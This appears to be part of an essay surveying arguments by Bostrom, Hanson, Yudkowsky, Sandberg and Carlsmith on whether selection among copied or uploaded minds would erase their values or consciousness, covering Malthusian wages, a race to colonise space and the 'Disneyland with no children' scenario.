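Bostrom objects to a falling share because of the lost opportunity, but he notes that strict property rights might confine the damage to resources the losing agents never owned. Those agents might also claim some new territory before their more efficient rivals took the rest. If growth stops after the thousandfold expansion, the spenders keep everything they had at the start. But without the reinvestors, they could have filled the same space about forty years later, so they lose two thirds of what they could have had. The economist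 Robin Hanson's work on a race to colonise space concerns such unclaimed resources.

A rival that takes a large share of resources can leave everyone else better off. Bostrom suggests that property-owning robots without feelings might reduce the fraction of resources held by agents with worthwhile lives, but increase the total enough that those agents end up with more. So a falling share is a loss to them only if they could otherwise have obtained more.

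Extinction requires wealth to change hands, and Bostrom thinks this might happen. Fitness-maximisers could rob the others openly, in a coup or a series of smaller attacks, or influence governments to pass laws that favour them. Wealth could move in both directions, but he expects more to flow towards the more productive side. Even a small net flow could eventually drive the other side to extinction. If the spenders held a third of the wealth when growth stopped, and lost 0.3 per cent of their holdings to the reinvestors each year, their share would fall to 1 per cent in about 1,170 years. Unlike a lineage with secure holdings, they would then continue to shrink in absolute terms.

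Still, Bostrom doesn't think a struggle over resources automatically leads to extinction. When two plant species compete for the same niche, one might expect the less efficient one to die out eventually. But intelligent agents can form alliances, and there is no reason for all those with hobbies to be on one side. If minds can verifiably and permanently commit to an alliance, some of those with hobbies might bargain their way into the winning coalition and be safe from then on.

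The difference in growth rates therefore supports only the prediction that the slower-growing agents' share will fall. Predicting their extinction also requires assuming that their holdings are insecure.

### Yudkowsky's limits on evolution

Yudkowsky opens his essay with Perry Metzger's prediction that natural selection will never end, because limited resources and competing actors that pass on their characteristics are enough to produce it. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves out how much selection there would be. In biology, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread, and evolution builds complex structures by adding one such gene to another. Evolution can do this because DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters per generation.

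Companies also compete, sometimes produce offshoots, and sometimes fail. But much of a company's character comes from the people who run it, and they can't be copied into its offshoots. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after about four generations, selection can't accumulate for longer than that. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. Stars that explode early are less likely to be visible today, but later stars don't inherit the traits of the ones that survived. Similarly, bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but the complicated features of the remaining companies come mostly from human design.

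Imperfect copying can stop selection from eliminating the spenders, even in the simple case of the two lineages. Frank, in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes selection as adding inherited information and imperfect transmission as reducing it. Suppose that each year 0.1 per cent of the reinvestors' wealth passes to copies that have picked up a taste for music. The spenders' share then settles at a third, where their gains from converts balance their losses from slower growth. If the figure were above 0.3 per cent, the reinvestors' share would dwindle to nothing instead. Errors could also go the other way. Bostrom warns that if agents with other ends sometimes lose them, such agents can persist only if at least as many others gain such ends.

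Yudkowsky makes almost the opposite argument about self-copying nanodevices that build things atom by atom. Their designers could encrypt the copying instructions so that changing one bit would scramble everything. Such devices would copy themselves too accurately to evolve, because selection would have no variation to work on. They would also run out of matter within a few generations, after which there would be little further selection unless many kept dying and freeing up resources.

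Exact copying protects digital minds from accidents like the one in Berglas's story, where a fault deletes a machine's paperclip goal. But it also preserves any differences that already exist. If a population contains reinvestors and spenders, the copies of each behave like the originals, and selection between them works better than it would if copying introduced errors. This is why Bostrom thinks that preventing mutations isn't enough if some of the first uploads already put fitness first. He adds that new kinds of agent could arise without copying errors, when minds learn, acquire new abilities or combine modules from different sources.

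A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes a related objection, that his conditions concern the evolution of complex structures and a great deal can happen without such structures evolving. The commenter imagines nanobots with a circuit that switches off their replication. If one bot loses the circuit, its descendants keep multiplying, and a single step of selection has a dramatic result. Ceasing to care about music seems to be a similarly simple change, because it may only require an agent to stop doing something.

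So low copying fidelity is a good reason to doubt that selection will change companies' values much, but a poor reason to doubt it for digital minds. The limit on resources applies to both, because even exact copies use up matter. Once all matter is securely held, each holder's share stops changing.

Assadi identifies rapid technological change as another possible limit on selection. A practice that is an advantage at one level of technology may be useless at the next, before it has had time to spread. If technological progress eventually slows down, selection will have more time. The argument works well for particular institutions or ways of fighting wars, but it is less reassuring about power-maximisers, because putting more resources into growth is likely to be an advantage at almost any level of technology.

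### The two routes compared

| | Argument from reasoning | Argument from selection |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | What an agent wants | Which agents hold the resources |
| Part of the Price equation | Internal-change term | Selection term |
| How many agents it takes | One | At least two, with different values |
| What it requires | A reason for the agent to drop its ends | Faithful copying, and slower growth for agents that spend on their ends |
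| Effect of goal-content integrity | Works against the change | Keeps the differences that selection acts on |
| What would prevent it | Agents judge new ends by their present ones | Growth stops while holdings are secure, or all agents grow equally fast |

The two arguments are easy to confuse, even in direct conversation. In one online exchange about the future of AI, a reader understood a writer to be saying that instrumental reasoning and evolutionary competition together would capture most of the future's potential value. The writer replied that the comment had been only about evolution. The writer also thought that universal instrumental values might lead machines to preserve some humans for the historical record, but called this "a different position on a different topic".

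## Malthusian growth and Hanson's colonisation frontier

In the example of the reinvestors and the spenders, both lineages kept getting richer, and the spenders lost only their share. In 1798, the English economist Thomas Malthus gave a reason to expect a harsher outcome. He argued that when the poor become better off, more of their children survive, and the larger population uses up the gain. Population therefore grows until the typical member has only enough to survive and reproduce. This is the *Malthusian condition*, in which very little is left for other things, such as music.

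### Two brakes on population growth

So far Malthus has been wrong. Average income can rise only if the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for two centuries. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom put annual population growth at just over 1 per cent and annual economic growth at about 3 per cent.

Bostrom attributes this partly to biology and partly to what people want. A couple can produce about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to mature. Most couples in rich countries also choose to have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom says humans are in an *evolutionary disequilibrium* because their desires suited their ancestors' surroundings but don't maximise fitness today. A man who cared only about having as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do.

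Neither brake has to last. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control. Culture might produce the same result sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist group who see high fertility as a divine blessing, average about nine children per woman and have kept growing even though many members leave.

Uploads would remove the biological limit on how fast a population can grow. A copy is an adult from the start, with all the original's skills, so Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. Expansion into new territory couldn't keep up, because even a civilisation spreading at light speed gains resources only as the cube of time. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of expansion, its resources would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled only once a century would grow 1,024-fold,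 leaving each member with 1/128 as much.

Better technology could get more out of the same matter for a while. Hanson thinks that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, might start to double every two weeks within this century. But he expects useful innovation to run out eventually, while copying need not slow down until copies can't earn enough to keep existing. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

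### A contract lawyer and her copies

Wages could fall even if almost nobody wanted to multiply. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she might agree if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on a lawyer's wages. If wages are far enough above the lowest she would accept, she might agree even if the copy has to start life in debt for its own brain and body.

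She can go on agreeing until wages fall to her minimum. A few uploads who reason like this are enough, as long as nobody stops them and they don't conspire to keep wages up. Many other contract lawyers then lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one woman.

As this happens in one trade after another, the values of the upload population become those of the few original people willing to work for the least. Lenders speed up the process because these people are the most likely to repay the cost of a copy. Hanson expects attitudes to death to change too. An upload that regards losing a copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much can take profitable risks that others refuse.

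In Hanson's account, selection over many rounds of copying favours whatever brings a lineage the greatest long-term return, so he doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Uploads that are reluctant to copy themselves lose out, but so do those that copy themselves excessively because they like the idea, since they end up with less wealth and eventually fewer copies. Holidays survive if the rest makes workers productive enough to make up for the lost time. "Frills", which use more resources than they bring in, disappear.

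People who refused to be copied could prosper. Total wealth would rise, so someone with shares in the companies that lend to uploads might stop working and still get richer. Hanson tells such people to expect their descendants to be rich but marginal. The Malthusian condition therefore applies to people who live on wages, while owners would only see their share of total wealth fall, provided that their property is safe.

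Econlib calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but thinks it would finally work once people can copy minds like software. It quotes the forecast in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that wages would fall to near the cost of the hardware needed to run a copied brain. Another Econlib piece (2016) objects that the copies in the book are too human. It suggests that employers choosing a tiny sample of people to copy would pick the most robot-like, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. This would undermine much of Hanson's detail about how the copies live, but the objection still relies on his argument from selection, since it implies that selection would go further than he thinks.

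Machine intelligence can put pressure on wages even if the minds aren't copies of people. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machine intelligence in general. In this model, machines at first raise human wages, because people become more productive by working with them. Later the machines do most jobs themselves, and wages can fall.

### The assumptions behind the frontier

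A population that has used up its resources at home can still look for unclaimed ones elsewhere. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes the life of colonists a million years from now, at the edge of a wave of settlement spreading from Earth. The mathematics comes from a model in his earlier paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson (1999) reported on a mailing list that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit that paper, and his 2008 chapter still cites it as a working paper.

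In Hanson's model, technology has almost stopped improving and is available to nearly everyone. Useful resources lie in separate "oases", such as stars, with near-empty desert between them. Colonists send out "seeds", which might be as small as a grain of pollen or as big as a battleship. A seed that lands safely builds up an economy until it can send out seeds of its own, and this uses up resources that nobody can quickly reuse. Seeds fail more often the further they fly, so the fastest way to go a very long distance is to stop often.

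Hanson also assumes that a settled oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, so whoever arrives first keeps it. Finally, he assumes that nobody coordinates the colonists, since light-speed delays make it hard for people far behind the frontier to reward or punish those on it, or to enforce property rights in oases that nobody has reached.

Five functions describe the physical side of the problem:

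- The *oasis function* says where oases are and of what type.
- The *growth function* gives the resources a colony has after a given time at an oasis.
- The *cost function* gives the price of building and launching a seed, depending on features such as its speed and its hardness, meaning how well it withstands the journey.
- The *mortality function* gives the rate at which seeds fail in flight.
- The *targeting function* gives the chance that a seed wins an oasis, given how many others are already occupied.

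### Why only the fastest strategies stay in front

At the very front of the wave, every oasis ahead is free. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is therefore

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has available for seeds at launch, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. Colonists choose how long to wait before launching, how far to send the seeds, and how fast and hard to make them. Hanson looks for the choice that covers the most distance per year while keeping G at 1 or more.

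At the best choice, G is exactly 1. If each colony founded two others, some colonists could launch a little earlier, or aim a little further, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead, so the original group wouldn't be at the front. On average, then, only one of a colony's seeds survives, however many it launches.

The race could eliminate a taste for music. Suppose one lineage covers 10 light-years per hop and takes 100 years for each, with 20 years in flight and 80 years of growth before the next launch. Another lineage spends eight extra years at every oasis building concert halls. After a million years, the faster lineage has made 10,000 hops and the concert-builders about 9,260. The concert-builders are some 7,400 light-years behind, and other colonists took the best oases on their route long before they arrived.

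But if the music delays each hop by only one day, the lineage is 27 years late after a million years. That is less than a third of the time one hop takes, so a bit of luck could make up for it.

Most colonists fall behind sooner or later through bad luck, and Hanson uses two equations to describe what they do next. The *strategy equation* sets the value of a colony at a given place and time:

value here = largest possible (G × Q × value there)

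"There" is where its seeds land, and Q is the chance that a seed finds an unoccupied oasis. The *flow equation* describes how the population changes. Oases at the destination fill up at the rate at which oases filled up here, multiplied by G and Q and corrected for how colonists spread out in space. The equations depend on each other because colonists respond to crowding, and their responses determine how crowded the next region becomes. In a solution, everyone's behaviour is the best response to the crowding that this behaviour produces.

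Colonists who have fallen behind still try to get back to the front. As good oases become scarce, they accept worse ones, stay longer at each, and devote more resources to finding out which are free. Hanson also thinks they become risk-seeking, because a reckless gamble may be their only chance of catching up.

In his 1998 paper, Hanson assumes that selection has already had enough time to determine behaviour at the colonisation frontier, and he gives all colonists the same preferences. He then works out how colonists favoured by selection would behave. His equations don't show that selection will produce such colonists. That claim depends on the assumptions about diversity, inheritance and time.

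### Behind the frontier

Hanson originally wanted to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources in space. In his 1998 account, the colonisation wave uses the resources that are easy to exploit and leaves those that take longer. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front, so few inhabitants remain in the region they leave. Earth could then be an untouched place in a region the wave passed through long ago.

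In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai suggests that regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave the interior relatively untouched. If so, the interior might escape the race. Hanson doubts that it would stay untouched for very long.

By 2008 Hanson had a different view of the interior. A lineage can stay competitive at the front for a long time even if it occasionally leaves behind a few colonists with a tiny fraction of its resources. Those colonists could stop competing and develop what remains. Even if this happened at only a few oases, they could spread to nearby empty ones, and the whole region would become "lively and full". Because defence takes few resources, later arrivals couldn't push them out.

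Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving people behind, so Hanson calls the strategies of those who stay "somewhat arbitrary". They could depend on accidents in how colonists' behaviour is encoded. This greatly limits the prediction, since most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier. This competition determines who passes through a region first, but it has much less influence on how the people who stay there live. Arbitrary strategies aren't necessarily good ones, and the settlers might fill their region with music or with something nobody today would see any point in.

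Slower waves of colonists with different preferences might also follow, using resources that grow too slowly to interest the leaders. Hanson considers his neglect of such waves perhaps the most serious gap in the 1998 analysis. He calculates that a wave moving at less than 79 per cent of the leaders' speed would reach less than half the volume they do, though that is still a lot of space.

Hanson doesn't claim much confidence in the whole picture. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He also says he is neither praising nor criticising this future. Life at the front is as hard as the lives of most wild animals and most people in history, but he thinks the colonists can still find value, nobility and happiness in it.

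### How many generations?

Hanson says his approach needs enough stability of personality across generations, enough variation between personalities, and enough generations. Exact copying and goal-content integrity make the stability plausible for digital minds. Still, a million years is a long time for a mind to keep the same character while learning, and Hanson lists drift in colonists' preferences among the things he hasn't modelled.

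The number of generations is more doubtful. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in a single voyage. Anders Sandberg had helped to design a plan in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. The probes that arrive then send others to the stars around them. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that this takes few generations, whereas Hanson's short hops take many and so give selection much more opportunity to act.

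In the concert hall example, the eight-year delay put the builders thousands of light-years behind because they repeated it over 9,000 times. If the journey took ten hops, they would arrive about 80 years late, less than the time one hop takes. An agent could keep some fairly time-consuming tastes in a race that short.

Which picture is right depends largely on whether probes survive the journey. Sandberg finds an almost sharp threshold distance, which depends on the probe and its surroundings. Up to that distance, a few probes are enough for one to get through, but beyond it the number needed grows exponentially. Large rocks are so rare that a probe could cross the galaxy with a negligible chance of hitting one. Dust is a bigger problem, because at these speeds a grain explodes on impact, and astronomers aren't sure how many of the larger grains there are.

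Probes have some reason to stop even on very long journeys. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so it can travel farther by landing somewhere and launching again. For probes travelling at half the speed of light, an extra stop every billion years increases the distance they can reach by 86 per cent. But if stops are a billion years apart, there are very few generations for selection to act on.

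### How much fuel does the race burn?

The cosmic commons burn only if going faster keeps using up more resources. Suppose a civilisation turns a share f of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Sandberg shows that their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. If half the matter goes into probes, they travel at 87 per cent of light speed. If only a tenth does, they reach 99.5 per cent. The civilisation has given up four fifths of its probes to go about 15 per cent faster.

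The probes also have to carry fuel to stop. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe arriving at 87 per cent of light speed must start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and one arriving at 99.5 per cent needs almost 20 times. Dust and radiation limit the speed a probe can survive, and more energy is useless once it reaches that speed. Sandberg calculates that one solar system's worth of matter could send over 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at about 96 per cent of light speed.

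Delay can also be worthwhile, even for someone who cares only about winning. In one of his examples, a group races for a star 200 light-years away at 83 per cent of light speed and takes 240 years. Its rivals can manage only 55 per cent at first, but if they gather resources from nearby stars before heading for the target, they can get there in 214 years. Hanson likewise finds that colonists at the front shouldn't launch until growth at their oasis slows down, at least if the danger per light-year is constant.

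Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement needn't waste significant resources, but he allows for exceptions. If a route is dangerous enough, a civilisation might have to send enormous numbers of probes for one to survive. Rivals who have all reached the speed limit might also send extra probes because each has some chance of arriving first. And if groups lose the ability to enforce agreements before they have made good ones, they could waste a great deal through conflict.

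His calculations weaken Hanson's model most if single voyages can be very long. In that case, the makeup of the settled universe depends mainly on which groups had the most resources when the race began and what they wanted. If ships can travel safely only by stopping every few light-years, selection still acts over many generations, and a lineage can lose by waiting too long at each stop even if fuel is plentiful.

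### Wanting growth, or only producing it

Hanson's model doesn't require agents that maximise power. It assigns each colony a value, but this only measures how well the colony's descendants are likely to do. A lineage could get the same results from inherited habits, such as launching seeds 80 years after landing. Hanson compares these seeds to those of plants, which spread across deserts without wanting anything.

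On the same mailing list, Hanson (2003) wrote that, without unified control over the universe, the only natural preferences are those that result in the most progeny. But a preference can result in progeny without being a preference for progeny. The Hutterites have large families and want to live as they believe God wishes. The contract lawyer's copies take over her profession although she had no particular desire for copies. Even Econlib's humble workaholics want to serve their employers, which is different from wanting to grow.

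Wanting to win may still be an advantage when conditions change. Hanson expects oases to be much scarcer outside the galaxy, so colonists near its edge should slow down and save resources. A lineage that always launched after 80 years would do badly there, while one that wanted to stay in front could work out a new plan. Hanson suggests that some personalities might want to win at any cost, and that one or two such colonists at the start could be enough for their kind to dominate the front after enough generations. But his own assumptions reduce their advantage, because a habit that works well will keep working in a region where the stars are similar and technology never changes.

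An agent with a different goal could also work out a new plan. The forest machine might join the race because it could plant trees at every oasis it reached. It would have the same reason as a power-maximiser to slow down at the galaxy's edge, but would behave differently from one after its seeds had left. By Hanson's account, it could leave a few colonists at the oasis without losing much ground in the race, and they could hold the oasis and plant a forest with whatever resources the launch hadn't used.

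## Bostrom's society with no one to benefit

The forest machine could plant trees at every oasis it reached, with nobody there to walk among them. Its goal would have survived the race, but nobody would benefit. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways competition could lead to this kind of loss. In one, minds break into pieces and consciousness disappears. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up everything that people enjoy for its own sake.

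Bostrom presents both as counterexamples to what he calls the Panglossian view, named after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, we can trust evolution to go on improving things because it has led from primitive life to creatures with minds. He thinks this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, any observers would still see a long history of success in their own past.

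A process can also stop being good for those it has produced. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview, Carlsmith imagines a medium-sized fish that owes its existence to a process producing ever bigger fish. The fish can be glad the process produced it without wanting the process to continue, because the next, bigger fish may eat it. Bostrom says we have no strong reason to assume his two scenarios won't happen, but he doesn't predict that either will.

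### The mindless outsourcers

The story begins with people who upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, or *modules*, and connect them to parts of other minds. One module might do arithmetic and another might find the right words. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the other modules and so earn more, which creates pressure to conform. If several standards survive, some modules specialise in translating between them.

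An upload that wants to stay competitive outsources one function after another. It starts with an arithmetic program to do its accounts, then hires a language module to express its thoughts, since a professional does this better. Eventually it hires an executive module, which scans its goals and uses them to manage its property and personal life. Little then remains of the upload except a list of goals and some assets.

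Once uploads like this have displaced those that do their own thinking, the economy consists of modules. Some might work alone and others in vast colonies, and some groups might be as complex as a human mind but organised quite differently. To decide whether any of them would matter morally, Bostrom looks at things today that are larger or smaller than a person. A corporation contains people, but most of us assume that it feels nothing beyond what they feel, and we close it down without regret if it no longer serves anyone. We also don't think it wrong to delete a piece of code, and a surgeon who cuts out the part of a brain that causes epilepsy isn't harming that part. If the new arrangements are like this, a society could be far richer and cleverer than ours but contain no one who could benefit.

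Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in chapter 11, on futures in which many agents share power. He describes a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, and calls it "A Disneyland with no children".

### What has to be true

The scenario depends on four premises.

1. Minds can be split into modules that work in new combinations.
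2. Combinations of modules do the same work more cheaply than whole minds.
3. The cheapest combinations are not conscious.
4. Nothing stops them from spreading.

Bostrom admits that the first two might be false. A mathematics module may have to fit the particular language module it works with, and both may have to fit the executive module. If so, standard parts would work badly together, and the most efficient unit might be roughly the size of a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts at will or send large amounts of data directly to other brains.

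Bostrom also mentions, but does not pursue, the economics of the firm. A firm could buy every service from outside, but finding suppliers and agreeing terms is costly, so it does some of the work itself. A mind might do the same if explaining a problem to an outside module took longer than solving it. This would limit outsourcing, though easier communication between modules could allow more of it.

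Bostrom gives the least support to the premise about consciousness, which needs it most. Consciousness might survive inside a single module, or a colony of modules might be conscious as a whole. His comparison with corporations helps us imagine that neither happens, but gives no reason to expect it. On the last premise, he thinks that a singleton could prevent the spread, and perhaps that nothing else could.

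### Keeping the ends and losing the beneficiary

Outsourcing doesn't have to change what an agent wants. Suppose an upload's only final value is for the world to contain as much great music as possible. It hires an accountant to free up money for orchestras, and an executive module because the module is better at choosing which orchestras to fund. It used to attend the concerts, but listening takes computing power that could go toward more concerts, and its goal doesn't require an audience. So it stops listening and then shuts down the parts of itself that could listen.

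Each step is rational by the upload's own standard. Goal-content integrity gives it no reason to object, because the executive module will keep funding music as reliably as before. Machines end up performing symphonies with no one to hear them. This loss differs from the one in the argument from reasoning, where the agent would have given up music for power.

An upload that wants to *enjoy* music, however, has a good reason to keep the parts it listens with, even if it still hires the accountant. It could lose them by mistake. A patient who loses a small piece of brain usually remains conscious, so an upload might replace one piece after another, find each time that nothing seems wrong, and eventually replace too much. It might not be able to tell afterwards, because if the hired language module produces the same reports the upload used to give, the system will still say that it enjoys music.

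Selection could also remove the listeners without any of them making a mistake. If listening uses a lot of resources, uploads that want to enjoy music will grow more slowly than uploads that only want music to exist. No agent loses its goals, but the goals that become common are those that don't require anyone to experience anything.

### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, good food, friendship and sport disappear. People enjoy these things because enjoying them was useful to their ancestors, or at least came with something useful, and Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that it will stay useful. If endless repetitive work is what succeeds, those who do it will come to dominate.

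How bad this is depends partly on whether the workers like it. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the middle of chapter 11 for an online reading group, lists some considerations. Employers would probably choose to copy people who enjoy working, and many of today's causes of unhappiness, such as injury, would be gone. But it isn't clear whether happiness makes anyone work harder, and if it doesn't, there is no particular reason to expect selection to preserve it.

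In the discussion that follows the summary, Hanson argues that uploaded workers would be poor only in the sense of having to work long hours. They wouldn't need to feel pain, hunger or cold, and their surroundings could look luxurious. Another participant replies that luxury would last only if it didn't distract them, because distracted workers would be outcompeted by workers who were indifferent to it. Hanson accepts this and points out that luxurious surroundings needn't be distracting. That seems right, but it means the workers would stay comfortable only if their comfort took almost nothing away from their work.

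Hanson also warns against rejecting such descendants too quickly. Foragers criticised the way farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial society. He asks people to look closely at what the inhabitants of a new era enjoy and take pride in before disowning them. This is good advice about the workers, who might enjoy bookkeeping and find our hobbies dull. It doesn't help with the outsourcers, because if Bostrom is right about them, they have no point of view for us to consider.

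Even a population of contented bookkeepers would fall well short of what Bostrom wants. He thinks a conscious world can still be badly impoverished if it lacks the things that give life its value. Such a population might satisfy someone who cares only about how pleasant experiences are. The work might also end. Once all available matter was in use and the last probes had left, the survivors could spend their resources on fun, if they still had a taste for it. Storing that taste might use very few resources, but even that could matter over enough generations.

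### Eudaemonic agents and the peacock's tail

Bostrom contrasts *eudaemonic* agents, which keep their consciousness and their hobbies, with *fitness-maximisers*. The first label describes what an agent's life contains and the second describes how well its kind spreads, so one agent could in principle fit both. Fitness-maximisers can also want different things. Some may want to spread, but the upload that turned itself into a music fund only ever wanted music.

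Competition would not eliminate flourishing if flourishing were itself the best way to compete, and Bostrom considers one reason to hope that it might be. People danced, joked and showed off long before modern wealth, and many animals do something similar. A common explanation is *costly signalling*. A peacock's huge tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it is reliable evidence of health, and peahens have evolved to prefer it. Art and play might likewise prove that an agent has energy and resources to spare. If future agents also need to prove such things to each other, art and play could survive because they use up energy and resources.

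He gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, there may be better ways to prove one's qualities. A bank today wants to see statements and proof of ownership, not a designer suit, and in future an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly. Third, a costly signal need not be worth anything in itself. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, publicly destroyed large amounts of accumulated wealth at potlatch ceremonies. Future signals might be as beautiful as a nightingale's song, but they might also have no value beyond what they signal.

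These are not all equally convincing. Copying would remove courtship, but agents would still need to impress allies, customers and enemies. Bostrom lists the quality of one's allies and the willingness to fight among the things that displays can signal. Auditing works only if agents allow it, and an upload might refuse because an inspector could copy a valuable skill from its mind, while a public performance would reveal less.

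But signalling would do little to protect consciousness, even if it protected art. A signal has to be observable, as a peacock's tail is to peahens, and nobody can observe whether a performer is conscious. If an unconscious music module plays equally well, the performance doesn't show whether the performer is conscious either.

### Does a capable mind have to be conscious?

Carlsmith compares the things we value to holidays, which would disappear if employers could hire minds that never got tired. Consciousness might disappear too, depending on what it does for a mind. Carlsmith thinks that question is still open.

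Consciousness may be closely tied to having a detailed model of oneself and keeping track of one's own internal states. Competition would then tend to preserve it, since these abilities are useful to almost any advanced agent. A mind that monitors itself can correct for its own errors and notice when a rival is tampering with it. Alternatively, consciousness may have been one of several possible solutions to the problems that human brains evolved to solve, or a by-product that did nothing. In that case, machines might solve the same problems without it.

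Carlsmith illustrates the doubt by imagining someone who doesn't understand flight but builds a machine that looks like a bird. It has wings, and perhaps they flap, but it probably won't fly. He thinks the comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because AI systems face many of the problems that brains evolved to handle, whereas the imitation bird has never been tested in the air. Even so, a machine could solve those problems very differently than brains do.

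Outsourcing makes it harder to rely on self-monitoring. An upload could hire someone else to keep track of its internal states, so the economy might contain plenty of this monitoring even if no single mind monitored itself.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal to build intelligent machines with no central controller. It finds no argument that intelligent action requires a conscious agent, but suggests that a system without central control won't be conscious. If both points are right, a loose market of modules could behave intelligently without being conscious. But Bostrom's uploads hire executive modules to make their decisions, and modules that take orders from an executive are under central control. This view may therefore not rule out consciousness in his scenario.

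*On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) argues that living things need to be aware of their current experience because of how they evolved, but that engineers could build artificial systems of any degree of intelligence without such awareness. It takes no position on whether this awareness is the same as consciousness in the philosophers' sense. Even if it is, the thesis is only that unconscious intelligent systems are possible, while Bostrom's scenario also needs them to be cheaper than conscious ones. An intelligent machine without this awareness might be possible but harder to build than one with it.

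Other work suggests that consciousness could appear without anyone planning it. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes that artificial agents in a sufficiently structured environment could develop the kinds of structure that theories of consciousness look for. It aims to design such environments and ask whether the agents might invent a word that means "consciousness". If this hypothesis is correct, competition could create the conditions for consciousness as well as remove them. But an agent might meet a theory's preconditions without being conscious, since the theory might be wrong.

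Researchers who want to assess AI systems face the same difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that derives a list of "indicator properties" from the leading scientific theories of consciousness. One of these properties is agency, which here means learning from feedback and choosing outputs based on goals. Successful competitors would presumably have a high degree of agency. The method assumes *computational functionalism*, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The survey notes that this view remains contested because some think consciousness depends on specific properties of living nerve tissue.

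If they are right, the disaster comes much earlier in Bostrom's story, because consciousness disappears when people upload themselves, before they outsource anything. Carlsmith argues against this with a thought experiment in which you discover that your brain is a computer made of gold, and someone runs exactly the same program on a computer made of silver. The silver version would say that it was conscious for the same reasons you do, and no step in the program checks for gold. He finds this persuasive for computers, but warns that a brain may be harder to copy, because its parts may depend so heavily on particular molecules that nobody could replace them one at a time without redesigning the whole system.

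*AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions the later inference that without consciousness, no one benefits. It argues that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, have wellbeing. On widely accepted accounts, a being can have desires and knowledge without conscious experience, and knowledge and satisfied desires are among the things that make a life go well. A society of unconscious power-maximisers might then be full of beings whose lives were going very well, because they wanted power and were getting it. Bostrom says that most people would value an alien mind as complex as a human brain only if they thought it capable of conscious experience. People who share that view won't be reassured by the power-maximisers' wellbeing.

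### What consciousness would cost

If consciousness does require extra resources, how much this matters depends on how many it requires and on how the agents make their living.

Suppose a conscious and an unconscious lineage of uploads start with equal wealth, and the conscious lineage's consciousness reduces its growth rate by a thousandth. When the unconscious lineage has grown a thousandfold, the conscious one still has 49.8 per cent of the total wealth. For its share to fall to 1 per cent, the unconscious lineage would have to grow by a factor with nearly 2,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. If consciousness halved the growth rate instead, the conscious lineage would have about 3 per cent after the thousandfold growth.

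So a small cost is harmless among agents that own property and keep it, but much more dangerous in the Malthusian condition, where wages fall to the cost of running the cheapest adequate worker. If an unconscious worker costs $999 a year to run and an equally productive conscious one costs $1,000, the conscious worker loses a dollar a year. An upload with a little investment income could cover the difference indefinitely, but a copy with only its wages eventually couldn't pay for its hardware.

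It also matters whether consciousness would disappear in one large step or many small ones. If a single change removed it and halved the resources needed to run a mind, people would be very tempted to make that change, but they would at least know which one to avoid. If consciousness faded over thousands of minor replacements, each might save so little that nobody would be under much pressure to make it, but nobody could identify the replacement that went too far.

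### Alexander's patterns in the economy

In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander considers what might happen even if the worst came true. He is at first more pessimistic than Bostrom. He thinks that if minds can edit themselves and each other, Malthusian competition is certain to strip out love, family, art and whatever else isn't economically productive. In his most vivid version, the economy consists of tiny, extremely fast agents that act almost entirely by reflex. An outsider who captured a sphere of it one metre across might describe its behaviour with a few simple laws, much as we describe a chemical.

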